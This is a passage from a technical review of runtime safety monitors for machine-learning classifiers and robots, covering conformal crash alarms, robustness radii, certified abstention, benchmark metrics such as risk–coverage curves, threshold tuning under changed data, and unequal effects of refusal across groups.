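On average, at most a fraction ε of future unsafe states will then be farther than r from every example. The rule needs no separate calibration set because the same examples are used for both the score and the cutoff.

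#### Nineteen crashes in a room

In a hypothetical example, a drone has crashed 19 times in a room, with positions on the floor plan given in metres. Seventeen crashes lie along the edge of a table at x = 6, spaced 0.2 apart from y = 0 to y = 3.2. The other two are next to a lamp, at (2, 5) and (2, 5.5).

For ε = 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the cutoff r is the longest of the 19 distances. Each table crash is 0.2 m from its nearest neighbour, and the lamp crashes are 0.5 m apart, so r is 0.5 m. The alarm zone is a set of overlapping circles of radius r, one around each crash. In the drone's full state space, which also includes tilt and velocity, the circles become balls.

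The alarm misses a new crash only if that crash is farther from its nearest neighbour than any of the 19 recorded crashes is from its own. The new crash would then be the most isolated of the 20. If all 20 are independent and come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the most isolated, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

With 18 crashes, k is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There are only 18 distances, so the miss rate ε can't be set to 5%. The lowest possible ε is 1/(N + 1), which is 5.3% for 18 examples, 10% for nine and 20% for four. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples.

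Using the longest distance also makes the rule sensitive to a single outlier. If the second lamp crash had happened at the end of the table row, the first would be 4.3 m from its nearest neighbour. That distance would become the cutoff, and the alarm zone would cover all but one corner of the room. A designer with 39 crashes could use the second-longest distance for the same 5%, which would remove the effect of one outlier.

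The 5% is only an average over possible sets of examples, as with other basic conformal limits. The true miss rate of an ordinary conformal threshold set on 19 separate examples has a 13.5% chance of being above 10%. This rule's miss rate probably varies by a similar amount.

The required ε depends on how often the robot fails. If a share β of all runs fail, at most εβ of all runs fail without an alarm. A designer who knows that 10% of runs fail, and accepts 1% of all runs failing without an alarm, can set ε to 10%, for which nine examples are enough.

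### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms, since a system that raises the alarm in every state misses nothing. It holds even if the distances are unrelated to danger. In that case, safe states would get the same scores as unsafe ones, and at ε = 5% the system would flag about 95% of the safe states. The choice of distance measure, discussed in the section on sparse data, therefore affects only the false alarms.

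The system tests every state during a flight, which makes false alarms more likely. The extra tests can only reduce missed dangers, since any earlier alarm also counts as a warning, but a safe flight of 100 states gives the system 100 chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe states independently, 63% of safe flights would trigger at least one. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring states are so similar.

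An alarm satisfies the guarantee even if it comes at the moment the robot becomes unsafe, which may be too late to act. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest that the person stop runs early or mark the state several steps before the failure.

#### Subtracting the distance to safe examples

The second version of the score uses safe examples as well:

h(x) = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)².

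The designer computes this for each unsafe example, again leaving that example out of its own search, and picks the k-th value as before. The limit on misses still holds because the proof works for any measure of dissimilarity, and the subtraction becomes part of that measure.

Suppose drones have flown safely through the room along x = 5.4, passing level with every table crash, and through two points one metre to the left of the lamp crashes. Each table crash now scores 0.2² − 0.6² = −0.32, and each lamp crash scores 0.5² − 1² = −0.75. The higher score, −0.32, becomes the cutoff. The alarm zone in front of the table shrinks from 50 cm to about 3 cm, so the drone can use most of the space between the safe lane and the table.

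The zone also changes shape, because subtracting the squared distances to one unsafe and one safe example cancels the quadratic terms and leaves a flat boundary. Each unsafe example gets a zone with flat sides, at most one for each safe example, and the full alarm zone is the union of these polyhedra. Unlike a ball, a polyhedron can extend without limit in directions where no safe example bounds it, so using safe examples reduces false alarms near them but can add some elsewhere. In the room, the new zone reaches two metres to the right of the lamp, over floor that no recorded flight has crossed.

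Feldman and colleagues show that this score is roughly proportional to the logarithm of f_S/f_U, the ratio of the densities of safe and unsafe cases, when the designer estimates both densities by placing a narrow bump around each example. Carlevaro and colleagues' ε-safe region uses the same ratio. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) applies a similar idea to detect likely classifier errors, rather than danger as in the drone rule, with a score that compares the logarithms of an input's distances to correctly and incorrectly classified examples.

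### Tests with simulated drones

In their first simulation, Feldman and colleagues flew a drone with a planner that didn't know about the obstacles in the room, and 52% of flights crashed. They fitted the alarm to 25 crashes with ε at 20% and ran 50 more flights with it. None crashed, but an alarm that went off in every flight would also have prevented every crash.

In a more informative, systematic test, they repeated the fitting 20 times with new crashes and tested each version on 500 flights. The share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within εβ for all the scores they tried. Subtracting the distance to safe examples gave fewer false alarms than using unsafe examples alone. A score based only on distance from safe examples did poorly, because new flights often started far from any recorded one. They plot the false-alarm rates as curves but don't give the numbers.

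They also compared the distance rule with neural networks, SVMs and random forests (collections of decision trees), each trained with and without extra weight on the rarer class. Only the weighted random forest did about as well. To give it a guarantee, they had to set aside 10 of the 25 crashes for calibration, so its lowest possible ε was 9%, compared with 4% for the distance rule.

A harder test used a drone that steered through a gate by camera. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The team reduced each image to 400 numbers before measuring distances, and fitted the alarm on 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights. The alarm's average miss rate stayed below ε with all four compression methods. Principal component analysis (a standard linear method) and a nonlinear variant gave the fewest false alarms, ahead of a large pretrained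 image model. Each check took between 0.4 and 24 milliseconds.

#### New kinds of failure

The rule misses failures unlike those in its examples. Feldman and colleagues tested this by recording crashes only from flights that began in one half of the room, with ε at 5%. The miss rate rose sharply as more test flights began in the other half, where the drone hit different pillars. When a quarter of the flights behind the recorded crashes also began there, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix of test flights. Having a few examples of each kind of failure therefore seems to matter more than matching their proportions.

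They also give a limit on the damage. Let d be the total variation distance between old and new failures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The miss rate can then rise by up to

N/(N + 1) · (2d − d²).

With 25 examples and d = 0.1, a 5% miss rate could become 23%. (The printed theorem has its inequality the wrong way round, but the proof supports this version.)

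Using the alarm zone to change the robot's behaviour causes another distribution shift. When Feldman and colleagues made the planner steer around the zone, with ε at 10%, crashes fell only from 52% to 32%, and the remaining ones were concentrated at obstacle corners. The guarantee covers failures of the original planner, and a planner that never enters the zone can only fail outside it. A fallback that intervened only after an alarm, by steering towards a recorded safe flight, cut crashes to 14%. They later flew this version on a real drone.

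### Distance to a change of label

The second kind of rule refuses a prediction when a small change to the input could change the label. It needs a classifier but no list of failures.

For a linear classifier with score h(x) = w·x + b, the distance is the one given earlier, where ‖w‖, the length of w, is how much the score changes per unit of distance straight towards the boundary:

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

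If h = 3u + 4v − 10, the point (4, 2) has a score of 10 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the point is 10/5 = 2 from the boundary. Work on images usually limits the change to each pixel instead, and all pixels may change at once. The score is then divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7 here, so lowering both u and v by 10/7, or about 1.43, is enough to reach the boundary.

Neural networks have no such formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, used software that tries to prove that no change of up to η per pixel alters the label. The largest η for which this is true is the input's robustness radius. They estimated it by binary search, starting with a range from 0 to 0.256 on their small network. At each step, they tested the midpoint and kept the upper half of the range if the proof succeeded, or the lower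 half if it failed. Eight steps narrow the range to a width of 0.001. A system that only has to compare the radius with a fixed threshold needs a single test.

An exact test is always correct but took 11 seconds on average for a network with only 100 neurons, so Liu and colleagues also used an approximate test. The approximate test sometimes fails to prove that a stable label is stable.

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) gives a small example of why that happens. The example tests whether an SVM's label can change if each of two measurements moves by up to 1. Treating every part of the formula separately puts the score between −9.2 and 12.7, a range that includes both labels. Keeping track of which parts depend on the same measurement narrows the range to between 0.2 and 3.1, which shows that the label can't change.

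On the small network, the approximate test took about a quarter of a second. Except when it returned zero, the approximate radius was 44% to 100% of the exact one. An approximate radius is never too large, so the error leads to extra refusals rather than false confidence.

#### What the radius separates

Liu and colleagues compared correctly classified images, ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong label. In a larger network for handwritten digits, the average radius of the first ten images of each kind was 0.0175 for correct predictions and 0.0064 for ordinary mistakes. For adversarial examples from two attacks that search for the smallest effective change, it was about 0.002 and 0.001. These attacks stop just after crossing the boundary, so another small change can reverse the label.

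The digit network had an accuracy of 98.62%. The first three columns come from 100 correctly classified and 100 misclassified images, and the last two are calculated from those three and the accuracy.

| Smallest accepted radius | Correct predictions refused | Wrong predictions refused | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.4% |
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 99% | 0.7% |
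| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 96% | 0.4% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 86% | 0.05% |

At 0.010 the rule also refused 95% to 100% of the adversarial images, depending on the attack. About three-quarters of the predictions it refused on ordinary images would be correct, because correct predictions far outnumber wrong ones. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few images, but a second random sample gave similar results.

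The rule did much worse on small colour photographs, where the network was right only 74% of the time. Images altered by one fast attack had about the same average radius as correctly classified images, 0.0017. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy. The attack may also contribute, because it takes a single step of fixed size instead of searching for the nearest boundary. The step was about 60 times the average estimated radius, so the altered image could land well inside the wrong class's region.

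An attacker who knows about the check could aim for such places. Liu and colleagues hoped to catch this by testing whether recent radii still follow a normal distribution, as they do for correct predictions in some of their networks. In a shuffled stream of images, the extra test prevented the refusal of about eight correct predictions in 100 but seems to have let through 28 of 400 adversarial images, all of which the threshold alone had refused.

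#### A later test on larger networks

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tested the same idea on larger networks. They searched for a change to the input that alters the label, rather than proving that the label is stable. The true radius can be no larger than the change they find, so their estimates tend to be too high, whereas Liu and colleagues' are too low. This mattered little for ranking predictions. Their fastest method divides the gap between the two competing class scores by the rate at which the gap closes, as in the linear formula. It handled 825 images per second on two graphics processors, compared with 952 for reading off the softmax confidence and between 6 and 60 for most slower searches.

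They also trained networks to give correct predictions larger radii than wrong ones. The table shows the share of correct predictions the system must refuse in order to catch 95% of the errors. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000.

| Training and confidence measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax | 59% | 46% |
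| Special training, softmax | 34% | 47% |
| Special training, radius | 14% | 53% |

Both the training and the radius helped on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the radius did worse than the softmax confidence that the network already outputs. Yan and Weng write that their method beats every other confidence score on every dataset, but on ImageNet this requires replacing the radius with softmax, and even then it isn't true for this measure.

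Making a network more stable doesn't necessarily make the radius more informative. Yan and Weng trained one network on adversarial examples, a common way to make labels harder to change. The median radius almost quadrupled for correct predictions and tripled for wrong ones, but the radius could not be used to distinguish them any better than before. The same kind of training did make them easier to distinguish by radius on a different network.

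### Certified radii and abstention

Randomized smoothing produces a guaranteed radius for large networks by changing the classifier. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common label. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) includes the standard calculation. Let p be a lower confidence limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the chosen label. If p is above one half, the label can't change within a radius of

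σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. If p is one half or less, this calculation certifies nothing, and the system abstains unless another method can certify the label.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, p is only 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network's answer. *RRISE* (2026) replaces the copies with a second model that predicts the result of the vote in one pass. It subtracts a safety margin from the predicted probability and certifies a label only if the remainder is above one half.

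Abstentions make results harder to report. *Robust Privacy* (2026) counts every input without a certified radius as an abstention, because leaving these inputs out would overstate the guarantee. In its tests of attacks that try to extract private information, it forces the model to answer. Otherwise, an attack that failed only because the model refused would look like evidence of protection.

A certificate that takes less computation uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves. If the gap is 3 and L is 2, the label can't change within a distance of 1.5 from the input. For a two-class linear classifier, L is exactly ‖w‖, which gives the earlier formula. For a neural network, the designer can calculate L once, before use, by multiplying the limits for the separate layers, and each check then takes milliseconds.

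Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that such certificates need careful software. They altered a network's weights so that its behaviour stayed essentially the same but an existing certifier gave false results. The certifier marked 98.42% of 10,000 test predictions as both correct and stable, although for 8,682 of them they found changes to the input, within the certified distance, that changed the label. Their own certifier comes with a machine-checked proof of its code. Even a proof may not be enough, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while networks round their numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives examples in which rounding makes formally verified certificates false, and presents a method that accounts for rounding.

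### Why a stable label can be wrong

Suppose a linear classifier for the room with the table and the lamp puts its boundary at x = 5.7, halfway between the safe lane and the table edge, and labels everything to the left "safe". The designer refuses predictions for points within 0.2 m of that line. The data table compares this rule with the alarm from the 19 crashes, using the half-metre cutoff.

| Position | Nearest crash | Crash alarm | Distance to the boundary | Label rule |
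|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5.6, 1), in front of the table | 0.4 m | alarm | 0.1 m | refuses |
| (5.6, 5.5), open floor beyond the table | 2.3 m | no alarm | 0.1 m | refuses |
| (2.1, 5), beside the lamp | 0.1 m | alarm | 3.6 m | accepts "safe" |
| (1, 1), floor without recorded flights | 4.1 m | no alarm | 4.7 m | accepts "safe" |

Near the lamp, the drone is 10 cm from a recorded crash, but the classifier labels its position "safe" and would still do so if the drone moved three metres in any direction. No straight line can separate all the crashes from the safe flights, so the classifier misclassifies the crashes near the lamp and its boundary lies far from them. The large radius only measures the distance to that boundary.

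A classifier that labels every input "safe" has an infinite radius everywhere. A useful classifier can't have a large radius everywhere, because safe and unsafe cases are sometimes close together. In the room, the safe lane is 0.6 m from the table crashes. If a classifier's label stays the same for more than 0.6 m around a lane point that is 0.6 m from a crash, the classifier must be wrong about either that point or the crash.

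Some definitions hide this problem by setting the radius to zero whenever the prediction is wrong, as *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does. That works on a test set, but a system in use doesn't know the true label and can't compute such a radius. A radius computed without the true label can miss errors. In Liu and colleagues' digit network, a quarter of the wrong predictions were stable enough to pass the 0.010 threshold.

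The crash alarm catches the drone beside the lamp because somebody recorded crashes there. The alarm has no recorded crashes near (1, 1), and the classifier has no examples there either. If someone has left a chair at that position, both rules let the drone fly into it. A density check would refuse the position whether or not a chair was there.

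## Benchmark experiments on accuracy, coverage and changed data

Every rule described so far compares a number with a threshold. To find out which numbers work best, researchers run the rules on labelled test data, where they know which predictions are wrong. They count the errors each rule catches and the correct predictions it refuses. They also have to account for coverage, because a rule can catch more errors just by refusing more predictions.

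### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a classifier's ten predictions are ranked from most to least confident, and the fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong. A very strict threshold accepts only the top prediction, a slightly looser one accepts the top two, and so on.

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
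| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The average of the ten values, 15.3%, approximates the area under it, and a smaller area is better. The minimum for three errors in ten is 6.5%, which would occur if the errors had the three lowest ranks. A random ranking gives 30% on average, the same as the error rate without refusals.

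Refusing more predictions doesn't always reduce risk. Going from 70% to 50% coverage raises the risk from 14% to 20%, because the two additional predictions refused are both correct.

The area weights confident errors heavily. The error at rank 4 counts at every coverage from 40% upwards and contributes about 11 of the 15.3 points, while the errors at ranks 8 and 10 contribute about 3 and 1. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* proposes averaging the share of all predictions that are accepted and wrong instead, so that the three errors contribute 7, 3 and 1 points.

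A small area can also come from a more accurate classifier rather than a better ranking. If a second classifier makes only one error but gives it the third-highest confidence, its area is 14.3%, which is lower than 15.3%, although a perfect ranking would have given it 1%. Confidence scores are therefore easiest to compare on the same classifier. The area also averages over coverages that no designer would choose, such as 10%.

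A system in use has only one threshold. At 70% coverage, the rule in the example refuses the three lowest-ranked predictions, two of which are wrong. It catches two of the three errors (67%) and loses one of the seven correct predictions (14%). Most benchmark studies of complete monitors report measures like these.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage and selective risk ignore the harm that a needless refusal can do. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* therefore proposes three other measures. The designer gives two scores to whatever follows a prediction, one for safety and one for progress with the system's task. Then:

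- safety gain is the average safety score with the refusal rule minus the average without it;
- residual hazard is the average safety score with a perfect classifier minus the average with the real classifier and its rule;
- availability cost is the average task score without the rule minus the average with it.

In the simplest version, the safety score is 0 for an accepted error and 1 otherwise, and the task score is 0 for a refused correct prediction and 1 otherwise. In the ten-prediction example at 70% coverage, the safety gain is 0.2, the residual hazard is 0.1 and the availability cost is 0.1. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without the rule, which here is the 30% error rate.

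The paper tests the measures on CIFAR-10, using ordinary test images and copies with altered lighting. The network classified 79% of the ordinary images correctly. Two rules were fitted to the training images of each class and refused images that looked different. One used the classifier's internal features, and the other used those of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

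With the classifier's features, the safety gain was 0.074, the residual hazard 0.251 and the availability cost 0.154. The rule therefore refused 23% of the wrong predictions and 23% of the correct ones, so refusing at random would have done just as well. The autoencoder rule refused 57% of the wrong predictions but also 45% of the correct ones.

Results also depend on what counts as a success. Some benchmarks count every refusal of an altered or unfamiliar image as a success, even if the classifier labels the image correctly, and ignore errors on ordinary images. The autoencoder rule had a much higher safety gain than the other rule under this scoring, which makes sense only if the classifier is reliable on every ordinary image and useless on every altered one.

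### SPROUT

SPROUT, a program from the University of Florence, combines many signals instead of relying on one. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe nine measures, which use the following information:

- the highest class probability, and how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes;
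- whether other classifiers agree with the prediction, including copies of a decision tree that each saw a different part of the training data;
- whether the input's features are within their usual ranges, and how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the input;
- the probabilities from a simple model that treats all features as independent;
- whether the classifier gives the same label to the 19 nearest training examples.

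A random forest uses all these values to accept or reject the prediction. It doesn't use the classifier's input itself, so a forest trained on some tasks can be applied to others. Zoppi and colleagues trained it on more than 13 million predictions from eight types of classifier on 29 datasets. They tested it on four datasets that were not used to train it: two on network intrusion, one on handwritten digits and one on faked fingerprint readings.

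The accepted-and-wrong rate stayed below 10% in every test, although some classifiers had error rates of up to about 40%. In the best case, a logistic regression misclassified 22.63% of network events. SPROUT refused 22.64% of its predictions and left no errors among the rest, so almost no correct predictions were lost. SPROUT did less well with a decision tree on the other intrusion dataset, where it caught half of the errors, but 40% of the predictions it refused were correct. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, fell from 14.8% to 8.4%.

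Zoppi and colleagues describe the 22.6% refusal rate as undesirable but unavoidable, since any rule that catches every error must refuse at least that many predictions. But a different main classifier might make these refusals unnecessary. SPROUT compares the logistic regression's predictions with those of XGBoost and other strong classifiers trained on the same data. If these are usually right where the logistic regression is wrong, the designer could use one of them instead and refuse far fewer predictions. A combined rule like this should be compared with its best component as well as with the unprotected classifier.

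Measures that compare the prediction with other classifiers account for 87% of the total importance in the random forest, and the two based on the classifier's own probabilities account for 6%. Agreement among the nearest training examples, the measure closest to a check for the decision boundary, accounts for 0.4% and is among the slowest to compute. It added very little to the other measures, but it may still be useful alone, because a forest can assign most of the importance to one of several measures that carry the same information.

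With only four test datasets, the result may depend on which four the researchers held out. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, therefore rotate the test datasets. For supervised classifiers on tables of measurements, they build five versions of SPROUT, each trained on 26 datasets and tested on the other five. They also build separate versions for images and for classifiers that learn without labels. Across 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers, they report that SPROUT consistently refused a significant portion of the wrong predictions, and sometimes all of them.

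Khokhar and colleagues warn that several measures don't suit images. Searching for the nearest training images is slow and may not separate the classes well, and the independence assumption fails because neighbouring pixels depend on each other. A designer also has to retrain the comparison classifiers for every new task, even when the random forest stays the same.

### Checking the output or the input

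SPROUT combines its signals into one decision, which makes it hard to see when each kind of signal helps. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested two simpler checks separately and together. The output check refuses a prediction when the probability of the predicted class is too low. The input check uses a second classifier to decide whether the input is of a known kind and refuses it if not. The combined rule refuses when either check does.

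Three of their datasets record network attacks (CICIDS18), air and oil leaks in a control system (MetroPT) and errors in software services (ARANCINO). Each classifier only had to distinguish normal operation from attacks or faults. The researchers removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data, so they appeared only in the test data, where they made up 20%, 12% and 8% of cases respectively. The table gives results for a random forest, with a decision tree as the input check. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

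| Dataset and check | Refused | Errors caught | Correct predictions lost | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.3% |
| CICIDS18, output | 9.7% | 68% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| CICIDS18, input | 23.1% | 81% | 15.0% | 3.1% |
| CICIDS18, both | 24.5% | 82% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| MetroPT, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| MetroPT, output | 3.8% | 9% | 3.1% | 11.9% |
| MetroPT, input | 12.5% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
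| MetroPT, both | 15.3% | 99% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| ARANCINO, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
| ARANCINO, output | 10.1% | 28% | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| ARANCINO, input | 7.9% | 60% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| ARANCINO, both | 16.4% | 74% | 12.5% | 2.0% |

On MetroPT, the forest's error rate was about the same as the share of oil leaks, the one fault missing from its training data. The output check caught only 9% of the errors, so the forest probably classified most of the leaks as normal operation with high confidence. The input check caught nearly all the errors and lost almost no correct predictions. On CICIDS18, the input check caught somewhat more errors than the output check but lost ten times as many correct predictions.

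The MetroPT result is so good that it raises some doubt. A decision tree needs labelled examples of both known and unknown inputs to learn to separate them. If its examples of unknown inputs were also oil leaks, the result shows that the tree can recognise a fault it has already seen, which is much easier than recognising a new one.

Output checks also need a separate threshold for each classifier. When Zoppi and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.8 on CICIDS18, the rule refused 62% of a logistic regression's predictions, 0.1% of a random forest's and 0.02% of XGBoost's. The random forest and XGBoost misclassified about one case in eight, but almost all of their wrong predictions had a probability of at least 0.8.

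Results on images were worse. The researchers rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30% of the test images. On one set of photographs, the AlexNet network was wrong 41% of the time. The combined rule that left the fewest errors refused more than half of the predictions, including 43% of the correct ones, and 29% of the predictions it accepted were still wrong. On pictures of fruit, a combined rule caught 86% of another network's errors, but three out of four predictions it refused were correct.

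Language models can also classify inputs using a fixed list of labels. In Li's 2026 tests on intrusion alerts, the conformal rule at a risk level of 1% refused about 97% of one such model's errors and about 11% of its correct predictions. Even in this good result, fewer than a quarter of the refusals were errors, because a classifier that is right 97% of the time makes few errors.

### Thresholds when the data change

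Older tests on changed data were discouraging. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three rules on 79 datasets with unfamiliar classes, noise, bad weather, sensor faults or deliberate attacks. One rule relied on reconstructing the image, another checked whether the network's internal values were within their training range, and a third, called ODIN, used rescaled confidence. The researchers scored each rule from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 meaning no better than chance.

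When the images came from unfamiliar classes, the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Other changes gave erratic results. The reconstruction rule scored 0.81 on German traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the rules were no more accurate than random ones. Even on unchanged images of traffic signs, adding a rule lowered the network's score from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64.

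These results probably understate what the methods can do. The network was a small, old design with about 100,000 parameters. ODIN's threshold also seems to have been a problem. The researchers set it at the lowest confidence that the network gave to any training image, so it should have refused almost no ordinary images, but in one test on traffic signs it refused 99% of them. ODIN's rescaling pushes all confidences very close to an even split between the classes, which for 43 kinds of sign is 0.0233. The threshold was 0.0237, so a tiny mismatch between the training and test images could have put nearly all the test images below it.

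#### Choosing a threshold without knowing the change

A score that separates right from wrong predictions quite well can still be useless if its threshold is bad. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well designers can set thresholds for changes they don't foresee. They combined three image datasets, two network designs and four scores into 24 rules. The scores were the highest class probability, a related measure called energy, the distance from the average features of each class, and a check on the range of the features. They tested each rule on nine changes: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three alterations such as blur, and three kinds of attack.

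For each change, they chose a threshold on four different sets of images:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and images with the change they were about to test;
- ordinary images and images with the other eight changes;
- ordinary images and images with all nine changes.

They then tested each threshold on new images, both ordinary and changed. Thresholds worked best when the designer had tuned them only on the change used in the test. Adding the other eight changes to the tuning set made the results worse. With those eight in the set, also including the tested change made no significant difference, because it was only a small part of the mixture.

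Dang and colleagues illustrate the reason with one of their attacks. Some of its changes barely affect the image but cause errors, while others make the image look very unusual without changing the label. Together, these changes spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, so a threshold that suits the mixture may suit none of the individual changes. The researchers recommend that designers who don't know which changes to expect tune the threshold on ordinary images alone.

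The results also depend on which measure designers use to tune the rule. One common measure, F1, combines the share of errors that the rule refuses with the share of refusals that are errors. If 70% of the tuning examples are errors, a rule that refuses everything gets an F1 of 82%. In the researchers' early runs, tuning for F1 led to thresholds that refused every test image in 116 of 864 cases. The geometric mean of the share of errors refused and the share of correct predictions accepted avoids this, because it is zero when the rule refuses everything. Tuning for the geometric mean also gave a better balance than the usual convention in research papers of accepting 95% of correct predictions.

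The study compares the methods by rank and statistical significance, so it shows which methods did better more consistently but not by how much. It gives strong reason to doubt published results that use the same kind of change in the data for tuning and testing, since a designer rarely knows in advance what kind of change to expect.

#### Whether thresholds kept their promises

Neither Dang and colleagues nor Ferreira and colleagues promised an error rate in advance, so their experiments can't show whether one would have held. In the *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* study, the researchers used data without the new attacks and faults to set each output threshold so that it would refuse about 15% of predictions. On the three test sets, with three classifiers each, the actual refusal rate ranged from 3.8% to 21.0%.

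The lowest refusal rate is the most worrying, because it came from the random forest on MetroPT, where 12% of the cases were a new kind of fault. The classifier confidently mislabelled the new fault, but a designer who saw the refusal rate drop from 15% to 4% might conclude that the inputs had become easier. Monitoring the refusal rate can therefore reveal that something has changed, but a lower rate isn't necessarily an improvement.

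Li's trials across intrusion datasets did test a promised error rate. The limit held there, but by luck rather than by design.

### Unequal effects across groups

Refusing uncertain predictions can raise a classifier's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, with image and text classifiers that refused their least confident predictions. The accuracy gap between groups also often grew.

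A prediction's margin helps explain why. The margin equals the classifier's confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes small positive and negative margins, so accuracy on the remaining predictions depends on how many large positive and large negative margins are left. In the table, the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the rule refuses any prediction with a confidence below 1.

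| Group | Average margin | Accuracy without refusals | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Both A and B benefit, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. Group C is worse off because its wrong predictions tend to be more confident than its right ones. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, when margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a condition on its shape, refusing more predictions steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

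A group's accuracy can start below 50% when the classifier relies on a shortcut that works for most inputs but gives the wrong answer for that group. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. It then misclassifies a waterbird on land with high confidence, so a confidence threshold doesn't reject the prediction.

The rule also refuses 48% of cases in group A and 67% in group B, so group B relies on the fallback more often. If the fallback is a delayed appointment or an extra identity check, members of group B face more delays or checks, even when the fallback is always right.

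Separate thresholds don't solve the problem in this example. Doubling group B's threshold raises its accuracy only to 77% and leaves its coverage at 5%, and a stricter threshold for group C lowers its accuracy further. Jones and colleagues got better results with training methods that made the classifier's accuracy similar across groups before any refusals. Refusals then improved accuracy in every group. A designer should therefore check each group's accuracy without refusals first, and then plot a separate risk–coverage curve for each group, because the average curve can look excellent even when refusals raise the error rate on a small group's remaining predictions.

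### What changes when refusals have consequences

In most of these benchmarks, a refused prediction simply drops out of the count. Including the fallback's errors can change which rule is best.

With the output check, the random forest accepted and misclassified 3.9% of all CICIDS18 cases and refused 9.7%. With the input check, it accepted and misclassified 2.4% and refused 23.1%. If the fallback is wrong on about 5% of the refused cases, the whole system's error rate is 4.4% with the output check and 3.5% with the input check. If the fallback is wrong on about 20%, the rates are 5.8% and 7.0%. The two checks give the same error rate when the fallback is wrong on about 11%. This comparison assumes that the fallback is equally accurate on both sets of refused cases, which a benchmark can't test.

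For the input check on CICIDS18, 43% of the refused predictions were wrong, so refusal reduces total errors only if the fallback is wrong less than 43% of the time. In one of the image tests, only 22% of the refused predictions were wrong. A human reader who also finds blurred or unusual images difficult might not have an error rate below 22%.

Most benchmarks also count every error equally, so a rule that catches 90% of errors may still miss the few that matter.

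*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* shows how much results can change when the evaluation includes consequences. In 53 simulated drives, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke, sun glare or missing blocks affected the camera image. The refusal rule stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

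The rule looked good on individual frames, catching 76% of those with a detection error and raising a needless alarm in only 9% of the others. But the outcomes for the car and the pedestrian were poor. About eight of the drives ended in an accident without the rule, and it prevented only about half of these accidents while reducing the car's availability by 80%.

The two results are compatible because each drive had 220 frames and a single alarm ended it, so even a small rate of needless alarms per frame will stop most drives early. A system that could slow down briefly and then continue would lose less time. The number of accidents prevented may be too high because the simulated car stopped instantly.

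## Trials with vehicles, robots and aircraft

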